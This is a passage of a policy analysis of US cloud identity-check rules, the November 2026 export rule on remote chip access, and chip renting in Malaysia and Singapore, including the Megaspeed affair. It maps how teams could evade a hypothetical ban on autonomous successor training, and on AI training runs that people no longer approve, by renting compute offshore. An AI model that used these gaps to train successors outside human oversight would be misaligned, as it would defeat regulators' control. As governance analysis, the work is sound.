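### What a small loop would have triggered

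The proposed identity check had no size threshold, so a foreign researcher who rented one GPU, even on a free trial, would have faced the same check as a company renting 10,000. This is a strength of the design. The project in which Claude agents worked on the supervision of stronger models used about $18,000 of computing. If a foreign team had run it on an American cloud under the proposal, the provider would have held the team's names, payment details and login records.

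The provider would almost certainly have had nothing to report, though. The training report was required only for large models, and the draft did not require providers to add small ones together, even if a loop trained forty in a day. The department might have lowered the size conditions later, but it would still have been defining a "large AI model". A small loop would therefore have left a file in the provider's records, but no one would have been prompted to read it.

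### The four renters under the rule

Renter A, the US team using an American company's machines in Malaysia, would have told the provider enough to establish that its members were US persons. The rule would then have stopped applying to its account, so the provider would not have had to verify the team further, keep its login records or report its training runs, however large. If the team had had a foreign owner with a 25% stake, the provider would have had these duties, but it would have had to report only very large training runs.

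The exemption for US persons would also have covered American citizens overseas, including members of A who moved to Kuala Lumpur and rented in their own names. If they formed a Malaysian company, it would have been a foreign customer, and an American provider would have had to identify its owners. Checking the company's owners but not the same people renting in their own names makes sense for a rule about foreign hackers, but not for one about a domestic ban.

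Renter B uses a provider owned in Malaysia or Singapore. The provider would have had no duties under the rule, because it has no American owner and no machines on US soil. If it resold capacity from a US cloud company, it would have had to run a customer identification program, but B's American members would again have been exempt once the provider established their nationality.

If the provider used its own machines, the rule would have missed renter C, the Chinese company, for the same reason. If the provider was reselling American capacity, it would have had to verify C's identity and report any very large training run. But C could still have rented the chips, because the proposal did not forbid Chinese customers. The government would have needed a special measure or another law to exclude one. The November 2026 rule on remote access uses export controls to address the problem.

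Renter D, the European university group on an American cloud, would have been the easiest customer to identify under the rule. The provider would have verified the group's identity, recorded where its members logged in from and kept the records for two years. But D has broken a European ban, and the American provider would have had no duty to look for the breach or report it. A European prosecutor who already suspected the group could have asked for the records, probably through the US authorities. If D's contract was with the provider's European subsidiary, even this would have depended on whether the subsidiary counted as a reseller.

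An American team would have the clearest reason to evade an American ban on autonomous successor training, but the proposal would have given it the lightest check. This followed from the Commerce Department's orders, which were to identify foreigners using American machines. Enforcing the ban would require the department to find Americans who rent machines abroad.

### Objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security summarises only comments on the 2021 notice, which were written before the AI provisions existed. The comment period for the 2024 text closed on 29 April 2024, but the department had no occasion to publish a reply because it did not issue a final rule.

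Cost was a common complaint. The department estimated that the rule would cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million in total. The range was so wide mostly because it didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. It assumed 25 affected providers for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one. It reached the higher number by adding every telecommunications reseller in the census data, though most of them probably sell no IaaS. The department refused to exempt small firms as a class because attackers could use them too, but it tried to reduce the burden by letting each provider design a program suited to its size and risks. It could not put a dollar value on the benefits, so the analysis doesn't establish whether the rule was worth its cost.

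Commenters asked that the rule be consistent with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy act. The department replied that the information was either unprotected or exempt, but did not identify the exemptions. The GDPR treats names and IP addresses as personal data, so for a customer like D, the rule's consistency with the GDPR would have depended entirely on those exemptions.

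Some commenters doubted that identity checks would work, since skilled attackers know how to get around them. The department did not really rebut this, and its "reasonable belief" standard allows for some false identities getting through. The criticism applies less to a research team that wants to operate under its real name, perhaps because it has investors or a university behind it. Such a team might easily pass a check by answering truthfully, and would worry more that the provider had kept a record of its identity.

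Others warned that the special measures would drive foreign customers to clouds with headquarters outside the United States. The department responded by requiring the secretary to consider the competitive harm to US providers before imposing one. Ordinary identity checks create the same incentive, though a weaker one. An honest company is unlikely to change provider over 20 minutes of paperwork, but a customer with something to hide has more reason to leave. Once it has left, the US provider can't question it or close its account. This is the strongest objection for offshore training, because a national identity rule works only while the customers it is meant to catch stay with the providers it covers.

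### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. That removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and most of the foreign-reseller rules. The 2021 order on identity checks, which Trump himself had signed, survived. A March 2026 White House notice extending the cyber emergency for another year lists both orders but marks only the AI order as revoked.

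AGORA's copy, collected in March 2025, still lists the rule as proposed. As of early December 2026 there is no known final version or formal withdrawal, so the rule is best described as dormant. The department could revive the identity checks under the 2021 order, although after almost three years it would probably ask for comments again. It would need a new order or an act of Congress to revive the AI training reports. No US cloud company currently has to follow either part.

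### Two other designs

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. One clause would have applied to operators of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. Operators would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly.

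The clause applied to Americans and foreigners alike, so renter A would have been exempt because of theRUN's small size, not because of nationality. The bill covered, roughly, models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, so a customer running a small loop would never have had to answer the question about purpose. Newsom vetoed the bill partly for a related reason, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A rule meant to find small loops would need to have no size threshold, like the federal draft, and to cover all customers and ask about purpose, like the California bill. It would also put far more customers through the checks than either design.

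The Cloud Security Act is much more modest. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, announced it on 26 June 2026. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries.

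There is some confusion about whether the bill also requires identity checks. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar said it would require cloud platforms to protect national security "by simply verifying the identity of their users". Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*, written before the bill had a number, also describes know-your-customer rules. Its wording is close to the title of a Gottheimer draft dated 11 January 2026, the House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). That draft would have required providers to verify all foreign customers and notify intelligence agencies when an entity associated with an adversary used their service.

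The official record of the House's *Cloud Security Act* (2026), which Gottheimer introduced on 30 June as H.R. 9546, suggests that the bill is the voluntary version. The bill's formal title mentions only "exceptions for notifications", and it refers to the section of federal law that restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. The sponsors probably dropped the mandatory checks between January and the end of June, while some publicity kept the older description.

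Even the voluntary version addresses a real obstacle. US law generally forbids cloud providers to voluntarily give the government customers' content or records, with a few exceptions such as emergencies that threaten life. Under a ban on autonomous successor training, if an employee of A's provider noticed something suspicious in the account, the company would face legal risk if it volunteered the records. It might wait for a court order that the government didn't know to request. The Cloud Security Act would not remove that risk in A's case, because its exception is for customers linked to foreign adversaries.

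## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

Since 19 November 2026, an export-control rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required data centres abroad, including foreign-owned ones, to look into whether their customers belong to Chinese companies. The 2024 proposal would have imposed no requirements on foreign-owned providers that used their own machines. The new rule covers them because it applies to American chips, regardless of who owns the cloud company.

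### Why renting did not count as exporting

Export controls were developed for things that move, such as machines shipped abroad or design files sent to foreign engineers, but a chip rented remotely stays in place. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the main US export-control rules, and it confirmed that view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes a similar position on software. Letting foreigners use a program on a company's US server was not an export, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

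The 2009 opinion mattered much more after October 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China but did not restrict rentals. Since November 2023, BIS has also required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a corporate group, so a Chinese group could no longer freely buy chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. It could still rent them from a Singaporean company that had bought them for itself.

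### Guidance, licence conditions and a bill

On 13 May 2025, BIS issued guidance on training AI models for Chinese parties. It warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign IaaS provider if they knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or help with weapons of mass destruction. The warning also covered providers that already had the chips and US persons who supported the training. It did not cover most commercial training, and a chip maker would seldom know what a provider's customer planned to do with a finished model.

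BIS announced at the same time that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published that January. The rule, titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on model weights, the internal numbers of a trained model. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds most of it, including the control on weights. That control could have applied to a team that trained a model abroad on American chips and then sent the weights to another country. But it covered only closed models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, so it would not have applied to the output of a small training loop.

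In January 2026, BIS created a way to license sales of certain advanced chips to China, with conditions on remote use. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the final recipient of the chips to run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. Applicants must also list remote end users that are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. These conditions apply only to sales under that rule, so they don't affect a data centre in Malaysia. But they show how BIS can impose identity checks on a foreign data centre without direct authority over it, by making the checks a condition of getting chips.

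The House of Representatives took a different approach in the same week, passing the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access, as well as the physical export of goods, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A vote in one chamber doesn't change the law, so *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) was premature in describing US controls as "no longer limited by geography". The Senate is not known to have passed the bill, which will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it doesn't.

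The bill essentially defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, including through a "cloud computing service", from somewhere other than where the item is. The dispute is about how much that phrase covers. It plainly includes IaaS. Read broadly, it might also include someone who types a question into a chatbot, since that person is using a distant chip over a network. A definition limited to IaaS would spare providers from treating every chatbot user as a possible export-control problem, but it would leave out managed services, where a customer can train or adjust a model without controlling the underlying machine. The broader wording seems safer for a law that only grants a power, provided that BIS uses the power narrowly.

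The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had left companies unsure which older controls still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that the November 2023 licence requirement did. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule did not affect it. BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing past breaches, which a commentary on the legal-news site Mondaq (2026) read as a possible sign of tougher enforcement. The guidance clarified who could buy chips but left renting them largely unrestricted.

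### A rule that BIS did not write

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", which means it applies before the public has commented on it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 export-control statute to issue the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment. Comments close on 19 January 2027, and BIS could still revise the rule in response.

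Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as the Commerce Department's own work. But in its press release, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS's staff must therefore interpret and enforce a text that other agencies drafted.

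Following a presidential order, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", which is confusing for anyone who has just read the Sanders–Casar bill. The rule lists better weapons, cyber-espionage, disruptive cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation as dangers, but not AI systems that train their own successors.

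### How section 744.24 works

The central provision is a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the export regulations. A party needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give covered companies access to more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP. The same applies to reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

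The regulations count a change in an item's use or user as an in-country transfer, even if the item never moves. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 5,000 chips to serve European customers, and a year later agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. This changes the use of the chips, so the company must get a licence before it provides the service. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this duty applies to whoever has the chips, including a company that took no part in the original export.

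The licence requirement therefore applies to the chips and what a data centre does with them, not to logging in. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which isn't quite right. Wiley Rein thinks BIS has substantially narrowed its 2009 position without entirely abandoning it. If an American cloud company installs a chip in Virginia, nobody has exported it, so section 744.24 does not appear to stop a company in Beijing from renting it. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control that rental directly.

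Factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, but under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims control over certain goods made abroad with American technology. The November rule keeps that claim worldwide for advanced chips. For this purpose, it also removes the usual allowance for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. A covered chip stays covered after a Malaysian firm builds it into a server. Chips too slow to appear in the relevant entries of the US control list remain outside the section.

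"Knowledge" has roughly the meaning it had in the 2024 proposal, and it depends on what the party knows at the time of the transaction. A chip maker that ships to a data centre built for a Chinese tenant would struggle to deny knowledge. One that sells to an operator with no customers yet might have none. In that case, the operator will have to apply for the licence if a large Chinese customer arrives later.

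### Covered customers and due diligence

Section 744.24 covers the same companies as the 2023 control, those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The location of the customer's office makes no difference, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore is covered. An individual's nationality doesn't trigger the section either, so a German university isn't covered just because a Chinese citizen runs its training jobs.

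BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. These checks go further than the licence test. If a Chinese investor holds 30% of a Singaporean start-up, the provider should find out about the stake, but the stake alone would not normally give the start-up a Chinese parent. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, set its ownership test at 25%.

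A company founded in China that has since moved its head office to Singapore is harder to classify. Its registration, senior managers and engineers may be in different countries, and a company registry will show only where it is registered. The section also covers indirect access, and computing provided "for" a covered company as well as "to" it. A data centre that sells through a reseller must therefore consider who the reseller's customers are.

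### Counting to 12 million

Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of many chips. Under the regulations as they stood in August 2026, reproduced by CustomsMobile, licence applicants had to add up the TPP of every chip. If the new section uses the same method, the threshold of 12 million corresponds to 750 of the chips in the earlier example. The threshold applies to capacity, so it doesn't limit how long a rental lasts.

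Operators must add together "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company with three such sites in Johor must count them as one. The definition does not seem to cover two unrelated operators that serve the same customer, and neither would normally know about the other's contract. This gap matters more for small training loops than for the largest training runs, which need their chips at one site.

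It is less clear whose use counts toward the total. BIS's explanation refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to volumes supplied to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 chips at the same data centre, none reaches 12 million alone, but together they use 16 million. The operator can concentrate on its few biggest customers if each customer's total counts separately, but has to establish where every customer has its headquarters if the totals are combined. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

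### Existing contracts and the exemption for recommender systems

Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions". The phrase suggests that they might lose access to new chips, but does not make clear that carrying on with the old ones would break the law. Losing access to new chips would be a severe penalty for an operator that plans to expand, but a weaker one for an operator content with its existing machines. Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate grace period, which ends on 21 December 2026.

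The rule requires no licence for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS exempts them because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. Many large Chinese internet companies run such systems, so the exemption may let a good deal of ordinary business continue.

The exemption is also the hardest part of the section to check. A provider can investigate where a customer's parent company is, but to apply the exemption it must know what the customer is doing with the chips, and the chips that rank products for a shopping site can also train a language model. Billing data might show a pattern of use that looks wrong for a recommender system. To learn more, the provider would have to inspect the customer's code or take the customer's word.

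SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The total may overstate lasting losses, because delayed contracts may resume once operators get licences. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may move training back to China and use overseas chips to run finished models. Running models abroad would not in itself be exempt, because BIS wrote the rule with both training and running models in mind.

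### Licences for five more countries

The other main change is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold to one buyer end up with another, probably in China. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

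This requirement applies even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. It does not apply when the company receiving the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there must wait for BIS to approve each application.

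The Commerce Department also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export-control system. Foreign companies and people involved in evasion could face temporary export bans or be added to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. Much will depend on how Malaysia and Singapore respond. The threats apply only to evasion of this rule, and hosting an American team's banned training would not help anyone evade it.

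### Past deployments and enforcement

Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments as "significant but contestable". These assertions matter a great deal to operators that bought American chips before November 2026 and rented them to Chinese companies. Under the 2009 and 2014 opinions, an operator could reasonably believe that renting out a chip was not an export to the customer. BIS can point to the 2023 control on chips destined for Chinese-headquartered companies and the May 2025 warning about training, but the control most clearly covers a Chinese company that receives chips, and the warning covered only particular military and weapons uses. If BIS tried to penalise an operator for ordinary commercial rentals before the new rule, the operator would have a good argument that the rentals were allowed under the agency's own published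 advice.

Enforcement will be difficult even for conduct after 19 November. A chip shipment creates customs records, and an inspector can check whether the chips are still in the warehouse. When a Chinese customer logs in to a data centre in Singapore, the login creates no customs record, and counting the chips would not show who is using them. BIS would have to learn about the customer from a licence application, the operator's records or an informant. BIS also has few staff in the region. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

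If SemiAnalysis is right that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, the existing controls on physical chips have also been evaded on a large scale. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that the new rule closes a loophole, and mentions suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The rule narrows the loophole but doesn't close it, given the threshold, the recommender exemption and the apparent gap for chips inside the United States.

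BIS does have one strong means of pressure. Data centre operators need new chips every few years, and most of the best ones are subject to American control. A large operator with a public reputation and plans to expand therefore has good reason to obey, even if no inspector visits. A company set up to serve a single customer for a short time has much less reason to.

### The four renters under the new rule

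Renter C, the Chinese company, is the customer the government had in mind. A provider in Malaysia or Singapore needs a licence to rent C more than 12 million TPP, even if C rents through a Singaporean subsidiary. Section 744.24 requires no licence if C rents less than that, so C could still run a small training loop. No ban on autonomous successor training applies to C in any case.

The section does not cover Renter B, the American team that uses a provider owned in Malaysia or Singapore, however much computing power it rents, unless it has a Chinese parent or is working for a Chinese company. The provider now has a reason to ask where B has its headquarters and who owns it, but B can truthfully answer that it is American, which will reassure the provider. The 2024 proposal had the same weakness.

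The rule could still affect B indirectly. B's provider needs a licence for each new shipment of advanced chips, and BIS could require identity checks on all customers as a condition, much as it did for sales to China in January. The provider would then hold records that could help an investigation into B. BIS has not announced such a condition for Malaysia or Singapore, and a condition aimed at diversion to China would probably focus on Chinese customers. The provider can also keep renting its existing chips to B.

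Renter A, the same team using an American company's machines in Malaysia, is no more affected than B. The provider can import chips without a licence as long as the exporter reports the shipments. A chip maker filing such a report would know which cloud company received the chips, but not normally who was renting them. The exemption might still make a ban easier to enforce over time. If American companies can expand in Malaysia more easily than local ones, a larger share of the chips for rent there will belong to companies that must answer an American court order, and more teams will be in A's position instead of B's.

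The rule is unlikely to affect renter D, the European university group. The group has no parent in a D:5 country, and whether its research is legal in Europe is irrelevant to a US licence. The rule could affect the group if, in a joint project with a Chinese company, it provided that company with computing power above the threshold.

BIS could adapt the rule's legal technique to cover A and B more easily than it could apply the rule itself. It has attached a condition on use to American chips and applied that condition to foreign owners long after the sale. A future rule could name autonomous successor training as a restricted end use for customers of any nationality, and B's provider would then need a licence before knowingly hosting it. The difficulty would be showing that the provider knew, because checks that can uncover a Chinese parent company would not reveal that an American customer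 had stopped approving its training runs.

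## Renting in Malaysia and Singapore, and the Megaspeed affair

Companies were renting American chips in Malaysia and Singapore long before exporters needed a US licence to send advanced chips there. Most of what outsiders know about the trade concerns Chinese customers like renter C. Those cases show how much of a rental a host government can see, and so how likely it would be to notice an American team renting there to avoid a research ban at home.

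### Who builds and who rents

The Malaysian state of Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore has little spare land or power and largely stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, which pushed builders into Johor. Malaysia has approved 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to ministerial figures in Mustaffa (2026), *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Only 55 of them were operating in November, according to Tan (2026), *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, so much of that capacity does not exist yet. Singapore's government put the country's capacity at about 1,400 megawatts in 2024.

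Data-centre and cloud projects made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), Mustaffa reports. The government therefore has good reason not to quarrel with Washington over chips, but also not to put customers off with intrusive questions.

The company that owns a data centre often doesn't own the chips inside it. A landlord such as Malaysia's YTL or Singapore-based DayOne leases space and power to tenants, which install their own servers and rent out computing time on them. Large American cloud companies often fill both roles. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, sell cloud services from their own Malaysian sites, as in case A. Smaller tenants that specialise in AI chips are called "neoclouds", and many of those in Southeast Asia offer Chinese clients remote access, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant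 cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

Estimates of the Chinese share of demand are rough. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators may have reserved half of their future power supply for Chinese clients, and that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" under the new US rules. He is a single anonymous source, but if he is even partly right, some operators will soon be looking for other customers and would welcome an American team with a modest budget.

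Singapore's role in the trade is more contractual than physical. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026) that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore are transshipped elsewhere. This fits Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2025, in which customers with billing addresses in Singapore brought in 18% of revenue but shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%.

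### Chinese companies that trained models there

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia in March with 60 hard drives in their luggage. The drives held about 4.8 petabytes of spreadsheets, images and video. The engineers' employer, a Chinese company that the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers used the servers to train an AI model and planned to carry home a few hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

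If each server held eight chips like those in the earlier example, the company could use about 2,400 chips, or 38 million TPP. That is roughly three times the November 2026 rule's licensing threshold, but no such rule existed in 2025. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken a local law. No prosecution is known to have followed.

The provider seems to have known who its customer was. According to the Journal, the customer first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the data centre later asked it to sign through a company registered in Malaysia. A stricter identity check would have made no difference unless the law had also required the provider to report the customer or turn it away.

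The hard drives were the only part of the arrangement that went through customs. The video on them took up so much space that flying it over was quicker than uploading it. A small training loop would not need to fly its data over, because the text for training a small language model might fill a few dozen gigabytes, which an ordinary office connection can send in an afternoon.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's biggest internet groups, were also training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres, usually under leases with non-Chinese owners.

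### Megaspeed's owners and purchases

The best-documented company in this trade is Megaspeed International, a Singapore neocloud. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) traces its ownership through company records. The company began in September 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. Huang Le Limited took it over in March 2023 and renamed it Megaspeed International. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was its managing director from then until November 2023, when a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became the sole owner. The same Singaporean man is the only registered director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm.

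Huang's role after 2023 is unclear. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), US agents who visited Megaspeed in June 2025 interviewed her as its chief executive. Her registered directorship had ended 19 months earlier. Megaspeed has said she left on 30 August 2025, but it did not answer Liang's newspaper when asked what position she had held. There may be an innocent explanation, since a chief executive need not sit on the board, but a provider that checked only the register of directors would have missed the person US investigators regarded as running the company.

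Megaspeed grew very fast. Nvidia gave it a coveted stamp of approval within four days of its creation in 2023, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today. The creation date presumably refers to the renamed business. According to Liang, Bloomberg also calculated that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025.

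Reuters later obtained internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totalling about $13.3 billion. That figure overstates the business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, as The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed some of the largest orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian company with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Speedmatrix ordered 2,362 servers with Nvidia's H100 chips for $578 million, and 2,248 servers with the newer H200 for $547 million.

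The customer that appears most often is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. The entries include refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, under an agreement that runs to March 2028. One supplementary agreement added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. The entry does not give the bit length of the operations, but even at 4 bits that is about 180 million TPP, 15 times the threshold in the November rule. Another agreement with Apex, worth $445 million, covers 2,248 "computing modules", exactly the number of H200 servers that Speedmatrix ordered. The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that Speedmatrix bought those machines to serve Apex.

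### Where the machines were

Malaysia's trade ministry has confirmed that Speedmatrix was a tenant in Malaysian data centres and brought its own servers and chips into the country, according to Tan (2026) in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The New York Times reported that some of these chips ran in a YTL data centre in Johor on Alibaba's behalf. The internal records list an $897 million agreement with a YTL company for 96 megawatts over seven years, as well as smaller leases with other operators. Malaysiakini also reported an 18-megawatt lease from DayOne. By a rough calculation, that lease alone could power 10,000 H100 chips.

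Other equipment was destined for Thailand and Indonesia. Bloomberg has also reported that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. If the chips needed a US licence and had none, someone broke American law. But Huang's link to the building does not show that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

### Investigations and replies

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to the joint statement. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers visited Megaspeed together that month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal part of the investigation.

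The affair became public in October 2025 and drew much more attention in November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November, and none are known to have followed by early December. Singapore's police and customs service have been running their own investigation. Authorities there questioned Huang and released her, and the prime minister said there was no basis for further prosecution.

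On 23 November the US government added Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix, Swiftdata and Apex, to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not conclude that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. US officials will, by default, deny applications for licences to supply these companies.

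Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. On 12 November it said it had hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and check its compliance with US export law. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says the company never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

Officials or company records confirm who owned Megaspeed on paper, that Speedmatrix ran its own servers in Malaysia, and that three governments have looked into the group. The reported scale of the contracts comes from documents that Reuters reviewed. Reuters could not determine which deals went ahead, who ultimately used the machines, or whether Megaspeed had any US licences it needed. The documents do not show hardware reaching China.

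It matters a lot whether the chips left Malaysia. If they stayed in Johor and Alibaba's engineers used them over a network, the arrangement may have been legal at the time, though prosecutors might still try to rely on the 2023 control on chips for Chinese-headquartered companies. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) traces the financing between the two groups, and the size of the deposits makes it easier to argue that Megaspeed was buying on Alibaba's behalf. Megaspeed could answer that customers in many industries pay deposits for capacity they will only rent.

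The Megaspeed affair suggests that a small research team would be hard to spot. Megaspeed was the biggest buyer of Nvidia chips in the region, and investigators had visited its office and requested its supplier's records. Yet 17 months after that visit, Singapore and the United States were still trying to identify the end users.

### Malaysia's rules

Malaysia's controls apply mainly when chips leave the country. The trade ministry said in AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) that nobody needs a permit to import AI chips. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through Malaysia. The government announced this rule ten days after press reports that Washington was planning to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, so American pressure probably contributed.

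The ministry also visits data centres as part of its routine monitoring. It had visited sites where Speedmatrix was a tenant, and in November 2026 it stressed that these visits had not cleared the company of anything. An inspector can count servers and compare them with import papers, but will not learn what customers are using the servers for.

Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though the ministry expects companies to take them into account. The ministry went somewhat further after the US blacklisting, saying on 24 November that Malaysia's investment agency would tell all data-centre operators about the seven listed companies and advise against hosting them, leasing them space or providing them with services. It also corrected the US list, which had placed one of the seven, the Indonesian company PT Megaspeed International, in Malaysia.

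This was advice, not a new legal prohibition, but commercial pressure can make advice effective. According to Malaysiakini, DayOne, which hopes to list its shares in the United States, began contacting its lenders the same day and is moving to end Speedmatrix's lease. A large landlord that wants American investors can drop a blacklisted tenant without a Malaysian court order, but it first needs the tenant's name, which the US government supplied only after investigating for two years.

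### Singapore's rules

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires permits to export or transship goods on a control list and to send certain sensitive technology abroad electronically. The list draws largely on international agreements. Customs law also requires traders to describe their goods truthfully. Neither law treats renting out a computer in Singapore as exporting it.

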